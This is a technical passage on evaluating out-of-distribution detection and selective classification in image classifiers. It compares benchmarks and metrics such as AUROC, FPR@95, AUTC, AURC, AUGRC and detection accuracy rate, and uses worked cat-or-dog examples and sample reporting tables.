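One test used a classifier trained to identify COVID-19 from chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The system had to accept chest X-rays from other sources and reject CT scans and X-rays of bones. SEM had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.22 for softmax confidence. That advantage doesn't extend to every kind of image the system should reject, since SEM's AUROC was only 0.53 when those images were everyday objects from CIFAR-10.

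#### Wrong answers that count as successes

Full-spectrum tests follow the label rule, so accepting a covariate-shifted picture counts as correct even if the classifier mislabels it. In OpenOOD v1.5, the standard ImageNet classifier correctly labeled about 76% of ordinary pictures but only 54% of ordinary and shifted pictures combined. A detector with a perfect AUROC would therefore accept the classifier's answers for the whole combined set, and 46% of them would be wrong. An operator who mainly wants to avoid errors should also report the result under the correctness rule.

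The shifted pictures in OpenOOD also show the classes the network learned, in new styles or under new conditions, so they don't test new sub-types. The 2022 benchmark did include Siamese cats and golden retrievers, but its published averages combine them with corrupted pictures, so the effect of the sub-types isn't visible.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret et al., 2023) introduced the BROAD benchmark, which treats corrupted pictures as inputs to detect, contrary to the full-spectrum rule. BROAD also covers new classes, adversarial changes, computer-generated pictures and pictures that show several known classes. Methods that were good at detecting new classes were inconsistent on the rest. The ICONIC-444 benchmark (Krumpl et al., 2026) contains more than three million pictures in 444 classes, taken with an industrial sorting machine. It supports both broad and detailed classification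 tasks, so the same objects can be used with different sets of labels. Because one machine took all the pictures, familiar and unseen classes should also differ less in style.

### Sub-types hidden in the training data

Benchmarks may also test pretrained models on sub-types they have already seen. Zhang and colleagues require classifiers in their benchmark to learn from the familiar training images, but make an exception for CLIP and DINOv2, which were already trained on huge collections. DINOv2 with a new last layer beat the ordinary classifier in all their detection tests. This makes it a good choice for an operator, but the result isn't evidence about sub-types that are new to the network, because DINOv2 may have seen the test sub-types before.

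To look for leakage, researchers can compare unknown classes that were in the pretraining data with ones that were not. If pretraining helps because the network has already seen the unknown classes, it should help more with the first group. Bitterwolf and colleagues made this comparison for networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and found no substantial difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the result applies only to rejecting unknown classes. A network that had already learned to group borzois with other dogs could still have an unfair advantage when tested on whether it accepts borzois.

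Removing a sub-type by name can also fail. WordNet doesn't link ImageNet's "police dog" class to any breed, but most of the pictures in that class show German shepherds. Removing "German shepherd" while keeping "police dog" therefore leaves the breed in the training data.

Outlier exposure can also cause leakage. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the outside classes that methods could train on were also in the test set, so detecting them was ordinary classification of known classes. Version 1.5 keeps the outlier, validation and test classes separate.

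### A procedure for the cat-or-dog classifier

The engineer should write down the treatment of each group before computing any scores. For an operator who wants new breeds accepted, the list might look like this:

| Group of pictures | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New photographs of familiar breeds | Accept |
| Familiar breeds in fog or poor light | Accept |
| Left-out breeds with close relatives in training | Accept |
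| Left-out breeds without close relatives in training | Accept |
| Wolves and foxes | Reject |
| Aeroplanes and furniture | Reject |
| A cat and a dog in the same picture | Leave out, or report separately |

An operator who prefers to have an expert review new breeds would change the third and fourth rows to "reject" and keep the same pictures. The remaining steps are the same for both operators:

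1. **Leave out whole sub-types at several distances.** In one run, remove only the borzois and keep the greyhounds and salukis. In another, remove all three, so that the borzoi has no close relative in training. Search the other classes for the same animals under different names.
2. **Rotate the breeds.** Repeat the split into thirty training, five validation and five test breeds until every breed has been in the test group once. With forty breeds, this takes eight runs, and the engineer can report the result for each breed.
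3. **Keep validation and test sub-types apart.** The validation breeds of one run are the test breeds of another, so fix the method of choosing the score, the temperature and the threshold in advance and don't adjust it after seeing the results. The outsiders need the same separation, for example wolves for validation and foxes for testing.
4. **Check the labels by hand.** Look at every picture if the set is small enough, and otherwise at a random sample from each group. Finding no errors among 400 pictures makes an error rate above about 0.75% unlikely. Show the doubtful pictures to a second person who doesn't know how the classifier scored them, since it is tempting to discard a picture as ambiguous once the classifier has got it wrong.

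## Measuring acceptance and rejection together

Most papers summarize a classifier's confidence scores on the test pictures with AUROC and FPR@95. Neither measure depends on whether the accepted answers are right, and good values on both don't guarantee that a particular threshold will work.

### Same AUROC, different results

Here are invented confidence scores from two cat-or-dog classifiers, each tested on five dogs and five non-pets:

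| | Five dogs | Five non-pets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.65 | 0.72, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52 |
| Classifier B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 |

There are 25 ways to pair a dog with a non-pet, and each classifier gives the dog the higher confidence in 24 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.96. Both also have an FPR@95 of 20%, because accepting at least 95% of five dogs means accepting all five, and a threshold low enough to do that also accepts one of the five non-pets.

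At a fixed threshold of 0.80, classifier A accepts four dogs and no non-pets, while classifier B accepts all ten pictures. A gives the same result at any threshold between 0.72 and 0.91. B could match it with a threshold between 0.94 and 0.96, but an operator would have to find that narrow range in advance. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures depend on a score only through its ROC curve. That curve plots the two acceptance rates against each other and leaves out the thresholds that produce them.

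AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the outsiders are, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that this can make a detector look too good. Suppose a threshold rejects 95% of non-pets and 5% of pets. If one picture in a hundred is a non-pet, only 16% of the rejected pictures are non-pets, so a reviewer checking them would mostly see cats and dogs.

Another problem with FPR@95 is that papers define it in two ways. Some set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of outsiders that are also accepted, as in the example above. *What Information Matters?* and *AnomalyClaw* (2026) set it to reject 95% of outsiders and report the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated a detector that scored 80% on the first definition and 46%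 on the second.

### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes classifiers like A and B. It uses an anomaly score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the confidence. They plot the share of familiar inputs rejected and the share of outsiders accepted at every threshold. Their measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), is the average of the areas under these two curves. It is 0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a score that carries no information.

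The area under the first curve equals the average anomaly score of the familiar inputs, $\bar{s}_{\text{in}}$. The area under the second is one minus the average for the outsiders, $\bar{s}_{\text{out}}$. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{out}} - \bar{s}_{\text{in}})\big)$$

The averages differ by 0.29 for classifier A and 0.056 for classifier B, which gives AUTCs of 0.36 and 0.47. A lower AUTC is better, and B's is higher because its scores are all close together. Three of the simulated detectors had the same AUROC of 95.5% but AUTCs of 19%, 35% and 43%.

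AUTC depends only on two averages, so it is sensitive to the scale of the scores. With two labels, an anomaly score of one minus the confidence is at most 0.5, so AUTC can't fall below 0.25. Doubling both the anomaly scores and the threshold changes no decision but improves A's AUTC from 0.36 to 0.21. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. AUTC is therefore a poor way to compare softmax with a Mahalanobis distance, since the result depends on how the distance is rescaled.

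They list two other limits of AUTC: it rewards scores near 0 and 1, which may conflict with calibration, and it weights both kinds of error equally unless the engineer changes the weights. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which covers AUTC in a study of arc welding, notes that it also does not measure whether familiar inputs get the right label.

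It is an open question whether a low AUTC makes a detector less sensitive to the threshold, and their own experiment gives mixed evidence. They moved the thresholds of two CIFAR-10 detectors from one reasonable setting to another. On pictures from a shrunken version of ImageNet, the share of outsiders accepted changed by 11 percentage points for the detector with the lower, and therefore better, AUTC (26%), and by 4 points for the other (34%).

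### Where the threshold comes from

The same experiment shows how much a result can depend on the pictures used to set the threshold. These are the error rates of ODIN, one of the two detectors:

| Threshold set on | Familiar pictures rejected | Shrunken ImageNet accepted | Scenes accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test collection separately | 4.7%, 4.4% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 18.5% |
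| Familiar pictures | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, as validation outsiders | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

For the first row, the researchers used the scores of each group of test outsiders to choose the threshold at which both error rates were equal. This makes the method look better than it is, because it uses three thresholds, each adjusted to outsiders that an operator wouldn't have seen yet. A deployed system has to use one threshold for everything. ODIN accepts half of the house numbers if the operator sets that threshold on familiar pictures. If the operator uses CIFAR-100 instead, ODIN accepts far fewer outsiders but rejects about a fifth of the familiar pictures.

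FPR@95 has the same fault when it is defined at a fixed share of outsiders caught, because the threshold is then set using the test outsiders. *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* also reports that some methods tune their other settings separately for each collection of outsiders.

#### A familiar threshold on new inputs

A threshold set on familiar data can still work well on unfamiliar data if confidence falls as fast as accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) chose a threshold for a model that saw 18 frames of each video, then applied it when the model saw only six. The error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, while the share of questions answered fell from 64% to 54%.

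In experiments by Su and colleagues, a threshold set on familiar pictures rejected few pictures from unseen sub-types, so most of the loss of accuracy showed up as wrong answers that the system accepted. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that picks a threshold to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit, here 15%. The error rate stayed below the limit on new pictures from the same collection but began to exceed it on corrupted ones.

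Precision also depends on the mix of inputs. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a threshold policy's precision fell to 75% when 30% of requests were outside the system's scope. Correcting for the new mix restored precision to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests.

### Risk and coverage

Evaluating a threshold on sub-types the classifier was not trained on requires two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs it classifies incorrectly. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

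Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, plot a classifier's accuracy on accepted inputs against its coverage, the fraction of inputs it accepts, and compare this curve with the best one its overall accuracy allows. A perfect confidence score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. If a fraction $a$ of all the classifier's answers are right, its accepted answers would then be 100% accurate up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ accurate at any higher coverage $c$. The 28% minimum error rate for Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 on unseen sub-types comes from one point on this best curve.

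The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it because it reflects both how many mistakes a classifier makes and how well it flags them. A failure-detection AUROC measures only the flagging, so a training method can improve its score by causing extra mistakes that are easy to detect. In a milder case they found in practice, a method called ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a dropout-based score, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate and gave the better AURC.

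Their benchmark is especially useful here because it includes unseen sub-types, from BREEDS and from the broad classes of CIFAR-100. These are AURCs, written as average error rates:

| Network and score | BREEDS, familiar | BREEDS, unseen | CIFAR-100, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax | 0.8% | 17.5% | 23.0% |
| Convolutional, maximum logit | 1.2% | 18.8% | 23.3% |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.2% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
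| Transformer, maximum logit | 0.3% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Softmax did best in every comparison in the table, which supports using it to catch mistakes on new sub-types. The transformer's results on BREEDS are weaker evidence because its pretraining on ImageNet probably included the "unseen" sub-types. Across the whole benchmark, none of the newer methods consistently beat the softmax baselines, though some did better on entirely new classes.

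Jaeger and colleagues also found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round many high softmax confidences to exactly 1, so the system can no longer rank those pictures by confidence. On familiar BREEDS pictures, switching the transformer to 64-bit arithmetic raised its failure-detection AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94.

#### A fault in AURC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, argue that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident mistakes. At low coverage, the system accepts so few answers that one mistake makes up a large share of them. They propose counting wrong accepted answers as a share of *all* inputs instead. Averaging this share over all levels of coverage gives the AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized".

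For ten pictures with one mistake, averaging over the ten possible levels of coverage gives:

| Confidence rank of the mistake | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Second highest | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Lowest | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Moving the mistake down one place cuts AURC by a third and AUGRC by a tenth. This matters because the most confident "mistakes" on CIFAR-10 were often ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of the 13 scores changed on five of six datasets. Small differences in the AURC table above are therefore not a good reason to choose one score over another.

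AUGRC also has a simple formula in terms of accuracy $a$ and failure-detection AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, it gives 1.0% for familiar sub-types and 13.0% for unseen ones. If the AUROC had stayed at 0.93, its value for familiar sub-types, the figure for unseen ones would have been 9.4%. About 70% of the increase therefore comes from additional mistakes and the rest from confidence becoming worse at flagging them, so better rejection alone could not have closed most of the gap.

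An average over all thresholds is better for comparing methods, but the operator still needs the result at the threshold they will use. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) ranked 20 confidence scores in 48 settings. In 83% of the settings, the best score by AUGRC, which averages over thresholds, was also in the top group by FPR@95, which uses a single threshold. However, FPR@95 left an average of 4.1 scores tied at the top, compared with 2.5 for AUGRC.

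### Separate rates or a single score

Averly and Chao fix one threshold and report the acceptance rate separately for five groups: familiar pictures the classifier gets right, familiar pictures it gets wrong, shifted pictures it gets right, shifted pictures it gets wrong, and pictures of unknown classes. An engineer can add unseen sub-types as two more groups, those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

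They set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly labelled familiar pictures, whereas most papers set it to accept 95% of all familiar pictures. Because mistakes tend to have low confidence, leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. With this change, every score they tested accepted fewer pictures from unknown classes, and softmax improved the most. Two papers can therefore report different results for the same detector just because they calculated the 95% from different groups of pictures.

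For shifted pictures, an F1 score combines two rates: the share of accepted answers that are right, and the share of right answers that the system accepts. More accurate classifiers had higher F1 scores, but this is partly automatic, because a system that accepts everything gets an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy. That is 0.53 for a classifier that is 36.2% accurate and 0.93 for one that is 87.7% accurate. The separate rates don't have this problem.

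*Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* uses a single score, the detection accuracy rate (DAR). An input counts as a success if the system accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The paper applies one threshold to five types of data and averages the score over the types, so that types with more pictures don't count for more.

These are the results for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that accept 99% or 95% of the clean pictures it labels correctly:

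| Type of data | DAR at 99% | DAR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| Corrupted pictures | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Pictures altered to fool the network | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| New classes | 39.0% | 74.6% |
| Unrecognizable images | 26.6% | 62.6% |
| Average | 48.1% | 63.0% |

The network's AUROC on the three collections of new classes was between 0.89 and 0.96, but it handled only 39% of those pictures correctly at the stricter acceptance target of 99%. The best of five training methods raised the average to 71% at the same target, but it handled only 2% of the altered pictures correctly. Every method did very badly on at least one type of data. The paper concludes that conventional tests greatly overestimate how reliable these classifiers will be in use.

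None of the five types consists of unseen sub-types. If an engineer adds inputs from unseen sub-types, DAR has to be read alongside accuracy. A classifier that mislabels 95% of new big cats and rejects every new big cat gets a DAR of 95%, as does one that labels 95% correctly and accepts every one. The first accepts no wrong labels, but it is useless for naming new big cats because it rejects them all.

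### What each measure rewards

| Measure | Best result on an unseen sub-type |
|---|---|
| AUROC or FPR@95, with new sub-types labelled "reject" | Low confidence, even when the answer is right |
| AUROC or FPR@95, with new sub-types labelled "accept" | High confidence, even when the answer is wrong |
| AUTC | As for AUROC, with scores close to 0 or 1 |
| Failure-detection AUROC | Right answers ranked above wrong ones, however many are wrong |
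| AURC and AUGRC | Few wrong answers, and low confidence on those |
| Averly and Chao's rates | Right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected, with each rate visible |
| DAR | The same two outcomes, counted equally |

Sending a correctly labelled borzoi to an expert does not improve a system's score on any measure in the last three rows. An operator who wants every new breed reviewed should report separate rejection rates for new and familiar breeds at the chosen threshold.

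### A table to report

Counts at the operating threshold are easier to interpret than any of these summaries, and they suit every policy. These invented results are for 1,000 pictures:

| Group | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sub-types | 850 | 5 | 45 | 900 |
| Unseen sub-types | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Unknown classes | 0 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
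| All pictures | 880 | 22 | 98 | 1,000 |

Across all pictures, 22 of the 902 accepted answers are wrong (2.4%). On unseen sub-types, 15 of the 45 accepted answers are wrong (33%). The overall error rate is much lower because nine in ten pictures show familiar sub-types.

A second classifier could have exactly the same bottom row without that failure:

| Group | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Rejected | Total |
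|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sub-types | 835 | 18 | 47 | 900 |
| Unseen sub-types | 45 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| Unknown classes | 0 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| All pictures | 880 | 22 | 98 | 1,000 |

Averages measured on real systems can hide failures just as large. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured how often a system's set of possible labels included the right one when it recognized human actions. When the person, camera angle or sensor changed, the average fell, but the rate for the worst action fell faster, nearly to zero. An engineer with enough pictures should therefore report each sub-type in its own row.

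Splitting the "rejected" column by whether the withheld answer was right makes the table even more useful. The split shows how many correct answers the threshold discards and gives the counts needed to calculate DAR and Averly and Chao's rates. The report should also state the threshold and which pictures the engineer used to choose it.

#### How little fifty pictures prove

The second classifier wrongly accepted 2 of 50 pictures of unseen sub-types, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.5% to 13.7%, using the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. With 20 wrong acceptances in 500 pictures, the rate would still be 4%, but the interval would narrow to about 2.5% to 6.1%.

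The first classifier made 15 errors in 45 accepted answers, so the interval for its error rate is about 20% to 49%, far above the error rate on familiar sub-types. Fifty pictures are enough to find a problem that large, but too few to show that a classifier meets a limit such as 5%.

These intervals assume that the pictures are independent, but pictures of the same breed are not. Listing the number of breeds beside the number of pictures lets a reader judge how much this matters.
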